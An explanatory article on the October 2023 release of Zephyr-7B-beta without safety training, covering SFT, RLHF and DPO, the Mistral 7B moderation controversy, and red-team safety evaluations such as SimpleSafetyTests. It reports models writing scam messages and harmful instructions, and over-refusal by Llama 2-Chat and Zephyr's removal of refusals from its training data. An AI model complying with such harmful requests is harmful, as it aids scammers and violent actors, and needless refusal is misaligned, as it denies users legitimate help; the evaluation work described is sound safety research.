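# The open release of Zephyr-7B-beta without safety training, October 2023

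## Open chat models and the Mistral 7B release, to September 2023

In October 2023 the H4 team at Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, released a small chat model called Zephyr-7B-beta. They made it by further training Mistral 7B, which the French startup Mistral AI had published a few weeks before. The team tuned Zephyr only for helpfulness, and wrote in the accompanying document that they had not aligned it for safety and that it could produce problematic outputs. That autumn's public controversy was about Mistral's own release, not Zephyr, but the two are easy to confuse because one model is built on the other.

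Both are open-weight models, which means anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's parameters on its own servers, so it can change the model or cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model can no longer do either after releasing it.

### From base model to chat model

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It learns a great deal this way, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights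 and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and Bush's dates in office, then stops.

That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but only its predictions of the answer's words are scored. A modest amount of data can be enough. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's models of that year, reports better results from a small set of carefully written examples than from millions of examples in third-party datasets. Meta stopped collecting examples at 27,540.

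Imitation has a ceiling, though, since the model learns from whatever the annotators manage to write, including their bad days. People are more consistent when they compare two answers than when they compose one. The second stage therefore uses preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these pairs first train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Its training minimises

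$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer that the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one that the annotator rejected, $r_\theta$ the score, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model towards answers with higher scores. As Lambert explains, SFT pushes the model towards a specific text word by word, while preference training works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid.

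*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out this recipe, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

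### Helpfulness and safety as separate goals

Nothing in this recipe by itself makes a model safe. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it followed the user's instruction in most cases, even when doing so could lead to real harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. They also noted that a model that follows users' intentions better is easier to misuse.

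Safety training aims to make a model decline harmful requests or answer them safely, and it needs its own data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, used two sets of human preferences. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful answers (known as red-teaming), for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of the two. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This is what one would expect if helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because the answer most useful to a bank robber would also be rated the least safe.

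Despite the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to favour help in ordinary cases and a polite refusal in harmful ones. The chat models that Bai and colleagues trained for both goals were very helpful and much less harmful, while those trained on helpfulness alone were far easier to red-team. Researchers already used helpfulness-only models as an intermediate step. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up paper, Anthropic researchers deliberately started with a purely helpful assistant and added harmlessness afterwards. A developer who stops before adding harmlessness therefore produces a familiar kind of model with predictable behaviour.

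Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, reasoning that detailed bomb-making instructions could count as helpful and still be unsafe. On pairs of answers where annotators saw a large difference in helpfulness, the helpfulness model picked the better answer 81% of the time and the safety model 65%. The gap was much smaller on the safety pairs, where the helpfulness model scored 90% and the safety model 94%. The helpfulness model was also trained on some safety data, which may help explain the smaller gap.

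Later work suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness are less separate than these set-ups imply. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) confirms that training one reward model on both creates tension between them within the model. But on tests designed to catch answers that only look helpful, the reward models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness.

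Safety training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues held the helpfulness data fixed and increased the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000 examples. Safety scores rose sharply, and average helpfulness, as measured by their own reward models, stayed level. False refusals became more common. They stayed near 0.05% on ordinary prompts but were much more frequent on 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

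A person who downloads a model can't see this history in its parameters, so a model card is published with it to describe how it was made, its uses and its limits. The next developer can learn from the card that the model lacks safety training and that they will have to supply it. The card doesn't restrict what anyone then does with the model; if anything does, it is the licence.

### Llama 2-Chat, July 2023

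Meta's release of Llama 2 shows how much a developer of open weights could do about safety at the time. The company published base and chat models in three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, free for research and commercial use. The chat models, called Llama 2-Chat, went through three kinds of safety training. First, annotators wrote adversarial prompts and safe answers to them, and Meta trained the models on these with SFT. It then used RLHF with a safety reward model. Finally, the team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of prompts, collected the safer answers that resulted, and trained the models to give them without the instruction.

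More than 350 people red-teamed the models, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Touvron and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks one person could write in an hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the 7-billion-parameter model. They held back a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, because they lacked time to red-team it enough. They also admitted that the tuning sometimes went too far and that users might find the model overly cautious.

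Meta (2023) added a guide to responsible use and argued that openness was safer because thousands of outside developers would find and fix problems. Users had to accept Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids many uses of the model, including for violence, weapons, illegal drugs, malware, disinformation and encouraging self-harm. The policy also forbids hiding a system's known dangers from its users. Axios noted in *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) that such rules could be hard to enforce once the code was out.

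Meta also released the Llama 2 base models publicly, without safety training, so anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without refusals could build on those. Meta had deliberately left toxic text in their training data, partly so that the models could learn to recognise hate speech. It told developers to deploy them only after significant safety tuning.

### Mistral 7B, September 2023

Mistral AI was a few months old, with founders from Google's DeepMind and Meta, when it released its first model on Tuesday 26 September (its own announcement is dated the next day). It posted a magnet link on Twitter without explanation. A torrent program can use such a link to download a file from the computers of other people who have it, so there is no central copy to take down. The *mistral-7B-v0.1* page on Hugging Face, which hosts an early copy of the files, describes them as released "with no further information",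 and the uploader had to guess at the training data and how to run the model.

Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), describes a base model with 7.3 billion parameters that beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark the company ran. The company released it under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use, and has no counterpart to Meta's list of forbidden uses. It also released a chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, fine-tuned on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face as a quick demonstration. The announcement now includes the sentence "It does not have any moderation mechanism."

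Mistral's statement about moderation was not there at first. Paul Röttger, a researcher who evaluates the safety of language models, compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's answers and posted about them on Twitter. 404 Media brought the story to a wider public with *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. According to the list and the site's own tests, the model would readily argue for ethnic cleansing and racial discrimination, and would give practical instructions for suicide, murder and making illegal drugs. The reporters compared archived versions of Mistral's website and found that the company had added the statement some time after Röttger's posts. A similar line on Hugging Face appeared only after the initial release.

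The list proves that the model would give such answers, but not how often. 404 Media gives no count of the unsafe ones, and its reporters found the behaviour erratic. The model explained how to attack a woman in the street, yet refused to say how a man might beat his wife and suggested a therapist. Which model they tested is also unclear. The article names only "Mistral-7B-v0.1", the base model, but a referral to a therapist sounds more like the Instruct version. The difference matters somewhat, because nobody should expect a base model to refuse anything. Mistral AI states in its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* that the model has no moderation mechanisms because it is a base model.

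Röttger's complaint about Mistral was narrower than the headline. He objected that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms", and told 404 Media that a company intending to share an unmoderated model should have said so explicitly from the start. He thought a well-funded company owed the public this, especially one that presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2. On this view, an open model without safety training could be acceptable if it came with a clear warning. This seems the strongest of the criticisms, since Meta had also released base models without safety training but had told people so.

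### Mistral's defence and its supporters

Mistral AI made its case for openness in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published on the day of the release. The company called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias" in AI. It argued that developers who hold the weights can choose their own guardrails and tone, while customers of a closed service must accept the provider's choices. It added that public institutions and companies could inspect open models for flaws.

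Mistral co-founder Arthur Mensch answered the critics at a conference in early October. "It was not a mistake," he said, as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a language model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He thought the best route to safety was to start with a model that can answer anything and have developers instruct it on what it may answer. He held application makers responsible for safe distribution, but accepted that companies like his should supply the tools.

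One such tool appeared that month in the technical paper *Mistral 7B*, by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues. It is a short system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that asks the model to avoid harmful content. With it, the Instruct version declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the team's own test, though the quality of its other answers fell slightly. The paper also shows Llama 2-Chat, under Meta's equivalent prompt, refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computer task. That is a fair criticism of Llama 2-Chat. But Mistral's prompt is optional, which leaves a gap in Mensch's argument. His argument suits a company that puts a chatbot in front of customers, but someone who downloads the weights for private use is both the application maker and the user, and can leave the prompt out.

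Other people liked the release for the same reason its critics attacked it. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technology, above all AI, praised it on Twitter as "based", a slang term of approval. 404 Media describes them as the same crowd that calls for "uncensored" models, which do whatever the user asks. One reader commenting on Slashdot's summary of the article, *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent* (2023), crudely accused the technology press of being in love with censorship. Advocates of open models also argued that such answers only repeat what is already on the internet. The reporters replied that the information may be online, but a search engine doesn't present it in the same way, since a Google search for ways to kill one's wife leads first to a domestic violence hotline.

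Mistral kept releasing models the same way after the episode. In April 2024, Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, called the bare torrent link the company's "now standard operating procedure". Mistral later offered separate moderation models that sort text into categories such as hate and violence, consistent with Mensch's view that safety belongs in a layer around the model.

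### The distilled chat models

Human data was the expensive part of this process for small teams, and by 2023 many of them avoided it by distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one, the teacher. Alpaca and then Vicuna, the best-known chat models trained this way, mostly copied only the SFT stage, using a teacher's answers instead of paid annotators' answers. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B and extended distillation to the preference stage, using AI models to supply the comparisons as well.

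## October 2023: how Zephyr was trained and what its makers said about safety

The first Zephyr model appeared about two weeks after Mistral 7B. According to Hugging Face's *Commit History* (2023), the team uploaded Zephyr-7B-alpha on 9 October and edited its model card the next day. The beta version and the paper followed later that month. The H4 in the team's name stands for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", but Tunstall and colleagues limited this project to helpfulness. They aimed for intent alignment, meaning that the model answers the way the user wants, whether or not the request is harmful.

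### Three training steps

Training began with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of 1.47 million conversations that other researchers had generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. The conversations cover 30 topics and 20 types of text. Researchers build such datasets by giving the teacher model a short, varied list of prompts. The teacher answers each prompt and writes a refined version of it, so the list grows into a large collection without human writers. The H4 team filtered UltraChat down to about 200,000 conversations and trained Mistral 7B on them in a single pass.

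The team took its preference data from UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 prompts, each answered by four different models. GPT-4 had rated the answers on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues do not name harmlessness among the criteria. For each prompt, the team used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than always using the lowest-rated one, to make the pairs more varied and the task harder.

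The last step was three epochs of DPO on these pairs. None of this needed human annotators or much computing power. The team's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, Nvidia data-centre chips.

### How direct preference optimization works

DPO, which Stanford researchers proposed in May 2023, doesn't need the separate reward model or the reinforcement learning used in RLHF. It was still disputed when Zephyr came out. Nathan Lambert, a Zephyr co-author who also wrote the RLHF textbook, described it in *RLHF progress*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, as one of the field's longest-standing debates since June 2023.

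The method starts from the aim of RLHF, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the model that SFT produced. For this problem the best possible model has an exact formula, which Lambert gives in RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The formula multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the SFT model, and a small $\beta$ makes moving cheap. Solving for the reward gives

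$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Tunstall and colleagues left the first logarithm out of this formula. It is only a slip, since the loss they derive from it is correct.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another answer to the same prompt. The loss for a reward model, given earlier, uses only that difference. Putting the new expression for the reward into it gives the DPO loss:

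$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big), \quad \text{where} \quad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols $y_c$, $y_r$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as in the reward model's loss. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now a frozen copy of the SFT model. The fraction in $h(y)$ divides the answer's current probability by its probability before DPO, so its logarithm is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. Multiplied by $\beta$, this logarithm serves as the answer's reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The loss falls when the chosen answer's reward rises relative to the rejected one's.

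At the start, the current model and the frozen copy are identical, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. For each pair, the training program computes the probability of each answer under both models, calculates the loss, and adjusts the current model to reduce it.

### A worked example from the model card

The team published its training log in the model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*. On pairs set aside for evaluation, the chosen answers ended with an average reward of −4.52 and the rejected ones with −8.32. A reply in *DPO*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, explains that such figures are scaled differences in log-probability from the reference model, not probabilities. The team set $\beta$ to 0.1, so dividing by it undoes the scaling:

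$$\frac{-4.52}{0.1} \approx -45 \qquad\qquad \frac{-8.32}{0.1} \approx -83$$

The log-probability of the chosen answers therefore fell by about 45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and that of the rejected answers by about 83. This matches the log-probabilities in the card, which went from about −254 to −299 for the chosen answers and from about −257 to −340 for the rejected ones. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so in a long answer each word became only somewhat less likely.

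DPO thus taught the model to rank the answers while making both less likely. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers, which grew from about 3 nats to 41. The lost probability must have gone to other answers, which were not in the pairs and which GPT-4 had not rated. Later researchers have seen the same thing elsewhere. Im, Danieli and colleagues note in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning* that methods like DPO can make preferred answers less likely, and they trace part of the problem to a mismatch in $Z$, the rescaling term.

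The log also shows when the fall happened.

| Point in DPO training | Fall for chosen answers (nats) | Fall for rejected answers (nats) | Loss on evaluation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the end of epoch 1 | 5 | 20 | 0.53 |
| Near the end of epoch 2 | 19 | 42 | 0.60 |
| End of epoch 3 | 45 | 83 | 0.75 |

By the end of training, the loss on evaluation pairs was higher than 0.69, the loss of a model with no DPO, though the model still ranked 78% of the pairs correctly. It must have been very confident in some of its wrong rankings. On the training pairs, the loss had dropped almost to zero. Tunstall and colleagues openly report this overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. To their surprise, it did not hurt the benchmark scores, and their best model was trained with three epochs of DPO.

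### Benchmark scores

The team relied mainly on two tests of chat ability, both judged by GPT-4. In MT-Bench, a model answers questions and follow-up questions in eight areas, such as writing, coding and the humanities, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 questions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

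| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 6.84 | – |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 7 billion | 6.88 | – |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | 7.94 | 89.37% |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.99 | 95.28% |

Zephyr's headline result was that it beat Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times its size, on MT-Bench and came close to it on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues write that their study's main limitation is the use of GPT-4 as a judge, because GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. This bias probably helped Zephyr against Llama 2-Chat, since Zephyr had learned from GPT-4's ratings and Llama 2-Chat from human preferences. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 69.8% and Zephyr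 61.4%.

The team acknowledged that Zephyr was also weak at mathematics and coding. In a sample the team chose for the paper to show the model's skill with mathematical instructions, Zephyr adds $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 and gets $12,000 instead of $14,000.

To find out whether preference training was necessary, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, using one epoch per stage. SFT on UltraChat alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and adding DPO raised this to 7.00. DPO without SFT scored only 4.76, because the model had never learned the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. Adding a second round of SFT, on the best-rated answers in UltraFeedback, to the UltraChat model lowered its score from 6.64 to 6.19. The model evidently gained something from training on worse answers as well as good ones.

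DPO produced a large gain on MT-Bench but not on AlpacaEval, though the paper describes the gain as large on both. The AlpacaEval score went from 85.65% to 86.07%, a rise of about a third of the uncertainty printed beside each figure. The 90.60% in the table is the score of the final model, which had three epochs of DPO.

### What the team filtered out

The team first ran SFT on the whole of UltraChat. The model tended to get capital letters wrong and to open its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, which affected about 5% of the data, and then applied several filters to remove the unwanted responses and focus on helpfulness. The paper seems to treat this as a matter of style, and a disclaimer before advice on cleaning a car is annoying and has no safety benefit.

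In the model card, the team described the filtering differently. They wrote that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" had raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but that the model was therefore "likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so". Neither document defines "in-built alignment", which presumably refers to the cautious responses, including refusals, that ChatGPT contributed to the datasets.

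The two accounts may well describe the same filters. ChatGPT's refusals often began with a remark about being an AI, much like the disclaimers that bothered the team, so a search for such phrases would probably have caught both. But the paper doesn't list the filters or count the refusals they removed. It also mentions filters only for UltraChat, whereas the card refers to "datasets" in the plural.

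Properly testing the claim about MT-Bench would require comparing two models that differ only in the filtering, and the paper has no such experiment. Its four-way comparison varies the training stages instead. Comparing alpha with beta doesn't isolate the filtering either, because alpha was trained with one epoch of DPO and beta with three, and alpha's model card already contained the same sentence about in-built alignment.

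Still, the claim is plausible. A judge scoring helpfulness would mark down needless disclaimers, and a model that no longer refused harmful requests would lose no points, because none of MT-Bench's eight areas covers them. For the same reason, a higher score is no evidence that the filtering was harmless.

### What the paper says about safety

In the introduction to their paper, Tunstall and colleagues call it "an important caveat" that they are concerned with helpfulness and have not considered whether the models "produce harmful outputs or provide illegal advice". Their closing section on limitations discusses the use of GPT-4 as a judge and whether the method would work for larger models, but not safety.

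Zephyr's makers also give a reason for leaving safety out. They write that safety data is harder to curate because distillation relies on the output of publicly available models. They don't explain why this makes it harder, but one possible reason is that a preference pair for a harmful request needs both a good refusal and a harmful answer, and a commercial teacher model with safety training will often decline to write the harmful answer.

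In the paper, the team describes safety as hard to add, but in the card it describes removing safety content that the datasets already contained. Both accounts can be true, since stock disclaimers are poor material for teaching a model which requests to decline. But someone who read only the paper would not learn that the team had made the model less cautious on purpose, or at least had known that its filters would have this effect.

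"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" includes an appendix with a few sample answers to prompts with harmful intent. One prompt asks for a scam text message. The SFT model and the final model both write one, and the final model adds a disclaimer that the message is fake and for educational purposes, which a scammer could delete. When asked to "roast" the user, the final model is politer than the SFT model and offers constructive criticism. The paper says that adding red-teaming examples to the DPO step would probably make the model safer. This seems right, because a model won't learn from DPO's preference pairs to refuse a scammer if no pair prefers a refusal.

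These samples are too few to show how often Zephyr complied with harmful requests, and the paper does not measure this. Other researchers later reported unsafe response rates.

### The licence of the alpha version

Zephyr-7B-alpha first came out under a Creative Commons licence that ruled out commercial use, for reasons unrelated to safety. In a Hugging Face thread, a software engineer complained that the licence made the model useless to them and asked for Apache 2.0, as with Mistral 7B. The team replied that it had chosen the non-commercial licence to comply with UltraChat's licence, and that Zephyr could probably switch to a permissive licence if the dataset's owners did.

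UltraChat's owners did switch, to the similarly permissive MIT licence, and the team then moved alpha to it too. The rest of the discussion is about copyright and contracts, and nobody in the thread brought up safety. One user asked whether commercial use would breach OpenAI's terms, which forbade using its output to develop competing models. Another wondered how a dataset with answers from Llama 2 could carry an MIT licence.

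### How the warnings changed

Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha* warned that the model had not been aligned to human preferences "with techniques like RLHF". It also noted that, unlike ChatGPT, the model had no filter on its answers as they came out, and that it could therefore produce problematic outputs. The first beta card repeated this warning and added that the model "should only be used for educational and research purposes". A copy of this early text survives on Hugging Face with a converted version of the model.

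The restriction appeared on the model card alongside an MIT licence, which permits use for any purpose, including commercial use. The licence is the legal document, so the restriction was in practice only advice.

The team then made two changes. In one, which Hugging Face records as a single-line edit, it replaced "with techniques like RLHF" with "for safety within the RLHF phase". This was an improvement because the new wording made clear that safety training was missing. The old wording was literally true, since the preferences used to train Zephyr came from GPT-4 and not from people, but it suggested that the model had gone through no preference training at all. It also didn't explain how the lack of RLHF was related to problematic outputs.

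The other change removed the restriction to education and research. It came after the change to the safety wording, because Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, an intermediate text, has the new wording but still includes the restriction. A later copy on Hugging Face omits the restriction.

The dates of these two edits are approximate. On 27 October 2023, team member lvwerra (2023) added a link to the paper in *Update README.md*. The early text contains this link and the old safety warning, so the team must have rewritten the warning after that day. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for the beta version lists the removal of the restriction without a date, between two numbered proposals for changes. Judging by the ages of discussions with similar numbers, both edits probably date from November or December 2023.

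The entry for the removal is titled only "Update README.md" and gives no reason. The team may have dropped the restriction to end its contradiction with the MIT licence, which it kept. The card stopped discouraging commercial use at about the same time as it became clearer about the missing safety training.

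## Reactions and safety tests, October 2023 to 2024

Most people who wrote about Zephyr in late 2023 focused on how much it could do for its size. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Zephyr was just ahead of Mistral 7B on benchmarks and could come close to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The site explained the training method but did not mention the lack of safety training. Geeky Gadgets ran the heading "Zephyr-7B beats Llama-2 70B". In *Inside Zephyr-7B*, the newsletter writer Rodriguez counted Zephyr among new models "incredibly well received by the AI community".

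The claim about Llama 2 relied on GPT-4 as the judge, and human voters saw it slightly differently. The research group LMSYS runs a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave Zephyr-7B-beta a rating of 1045 and Llama 2-Chat 70B a rating of 1069. The ratings work as in chess, where the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

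$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With a 24-point lead, the much larger Llama 2-Chat would win about 53% of its contests with Zephyr. Each model had more than 8,000 votes, so this small gap is probably real. Three other 7B models built on Mistral were already ahead of both, with ratings from 1075 to 1083. The votes recorded which answers people liked and did not measure safety.

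Researchers cared more about the method. Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, a lecture at Stanford, called Zephyr-beta the first DPO model "to make a splash". DPO had been public for more than four months before people found data and settings that worked, in autumn 2023. The H4 team found that DPO needed an unusually low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and other developers adopted this low rate as standard. The Allen Institute for AI then used DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, which in Lambert's view strongly validated Zephyr's results.

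In a later lecture for RLHF Book, Lambert wrote that Zephyr-beta, Tülu 2 and other models of that autumn "opened the floodgates of post-training research", meaning research on everything after the base model. Lambert co-wrote Zephyr and by 2024 worked at the institute behind Tülu 2, so he is hardly a neutral judge. But the claim fits the earlier period, when most open chat models stopped at SFT because few groups could get RLHF to work. Safety researchers also used the model. The Center for AI Safety, for example, made an altered copy of beta called *zephyr-7b-beta-CUT*.

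### Complaints from users and critics

In the model's discussion forum on Hugging Face, one user complained that Zephyr refused too much and asked whether anyone was making an uncensored version. It had failed the user's "censorship audit", a question about which ethnicity of women is the most attractive. The user said about 90% of models declined to answer, and took this as a sign that developers had removed much else from the training data.

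Others disagreed. One user who had tested alpha extensively found it fairly uncensored, but doubted that a completely uncensored model could exist, because a base model learns some refusals from web pages. Another recommended Mistral 7B Instruct as less restrained, and a third called it the best uncensored model of its size.

Complaints of this kind were common in 2023. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert lists stock phrases such as "As an AI language model…" and needless refusals among the typical faults of early chat models. The forum user's question was also a poor test of safety in the usual sense, because a model can avoid an awkward question about taste and still write a convincing phishing email.

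No critic appears to have singled out Zephyr on safety grounds at the time, and there is no known report of harm traced to it. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no harm occurred, since people who run a model on their own computers leave no record for others to find. The lack of criticism is easier to explain, because the H4 team had published a warning of the kind Paul Röttger had found missing from Mistral's release a few weeks earlier. Röttger did examine Zephyr, but as part of a test of many models that he wrote with six other people.

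### SimpleSafetyTests

*SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) is the best evidence on how Zephyr handled harmful requests. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 short English prompts that almost any chatbot should decline, with 20 in each of five areas: child abuse; illegal items; physical harm; scams and fraud; and suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Half are questions and half are instructions. In one, the user asks whether to start a Ponzi scheme, and in another, the user requests an effective phishing email.

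The team tested the prompts on 11 open models in early November 2023, through the hosting service Replicate, and on four closed models in late January 2024. Every model answered each prompt once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt instructing it to be careful, for a total of 3,000 answers. Three trained annotators labelled each one as unsafe or not, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 92% of the answers.

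The annotators accepted warnings and offers of support as well as refusals. They did not count an answer as unsafe if it was garbled or too poor to help anyone.

| Model | Unsafe, no system prompt | Unsafe, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (closed) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 1% | 0% |
| Jurassic-2 Ultra (closed) | 2% | 2% |
| Command (closed) | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0% | 0% |
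| Falcon 40B | 1% | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 9% | – |
| StableLM 7B | 23% | – |
| Vicuna 13B | 24% | – |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 36% | 17% |
| Flan-T5 3B | 37% | – |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 49% | 10% |
| Wizard-Mega 13B | 50% | 15% |
| Open Assistant 12B | 60% | – |
| Dolly v2 12B | 69% | 73% |

Beta gave an unsafe answer to about one prompt in three. Its rate of unsafe answers was highest on scams and fraud, at 55%, and was 30% or 35% in each of the other areas. Alpha's rate ranged from 0% on physical harm to 15% on child abuse. Beta was far from the least safe open model of its day, but Llama 2-Chat, also an open model, gave no unsafe answers to any prompt in the set.

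The safety prompt, which Mistral had published as an option for its own model, cut beta's rate of unsafe answers by about half. Vidgen and colleagues thought the prompt's origin made the large improvements in Mistral and Zephyr unsurprising. But Wizard-Mega, which is built on a Llama model, improved by more than Zephyr did. A simpler explanation is that a model tuned to follow instructions will often follow an instruction to be careful, though not always. With the same prompt, Mistral's chat model declined all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's own earlier test but gave 10 unsafe answers out of 100 in this one.

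### How far the figures can be trusted

With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 27% to 46% for beta and 5% to 16% for alpha, so the difference between the two Zephyrs is probably not due to chance. The 13-point difference between beta and Mistral 7B Instruct is less certain, and chance is a possible though unlikely explanation. Results for a single harm area are less certain still, because with only 20 prompts per area, each answer changes the result by five percentage points. Beta's 55% on scams (11 of 20 answers) has an interval of about 34% to 74%.

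How the team formatted the prompts may matter more than the sample size. Each chat model learns its own markers for the speakers in a conversation, but Vidgen and colleagues put "USER:" before every prompt so that all models received the same text. A model given an unfamiliar format may continue the text instead of answering it, as a base model would. Vicuna often did this, which surprised the team. Replicate may have added each model's own markers around the text, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

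It is also unclear which copy of beta the team used. One copy on Replicate, with a description taken from the early Hugging Face model card, ran with compressed parameters, which can change a model's answers slightly.

The paper gives Mistral's rate without a system prompt as 46% in one sentence, but as 49% in another sentence and in the table. The higher figure is probably right, since it is the average of the table's five area scores.

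The prompts are deliberately blunt, and most people never type anything like them, so these rates don't measure how often Zephyr gave unsafe answers in ordinary use. The set also has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Vidgen and colleagues present it as a first check, which can reveal a weakness but can't prove that a model is safe.

### The 2024 safety scores

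In 2024, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*. They asked six open models 24,250 questions written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 5, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Category | Mistral 7B Instruct | Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and illegality | 54.6 | 65.7 | 96.5 |
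| Unethical behaviour | 65.5 | 70.5 | 97.0 |
| Harm and safety | 72.8 | 73.4 | 91.4 |
| Privacy | 58.2 | 69.2 | 86.1 |
| Bias and fairness | 81.2 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
| Environmental and social ethics | 70.8 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| High-stakes professional advice | 71.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
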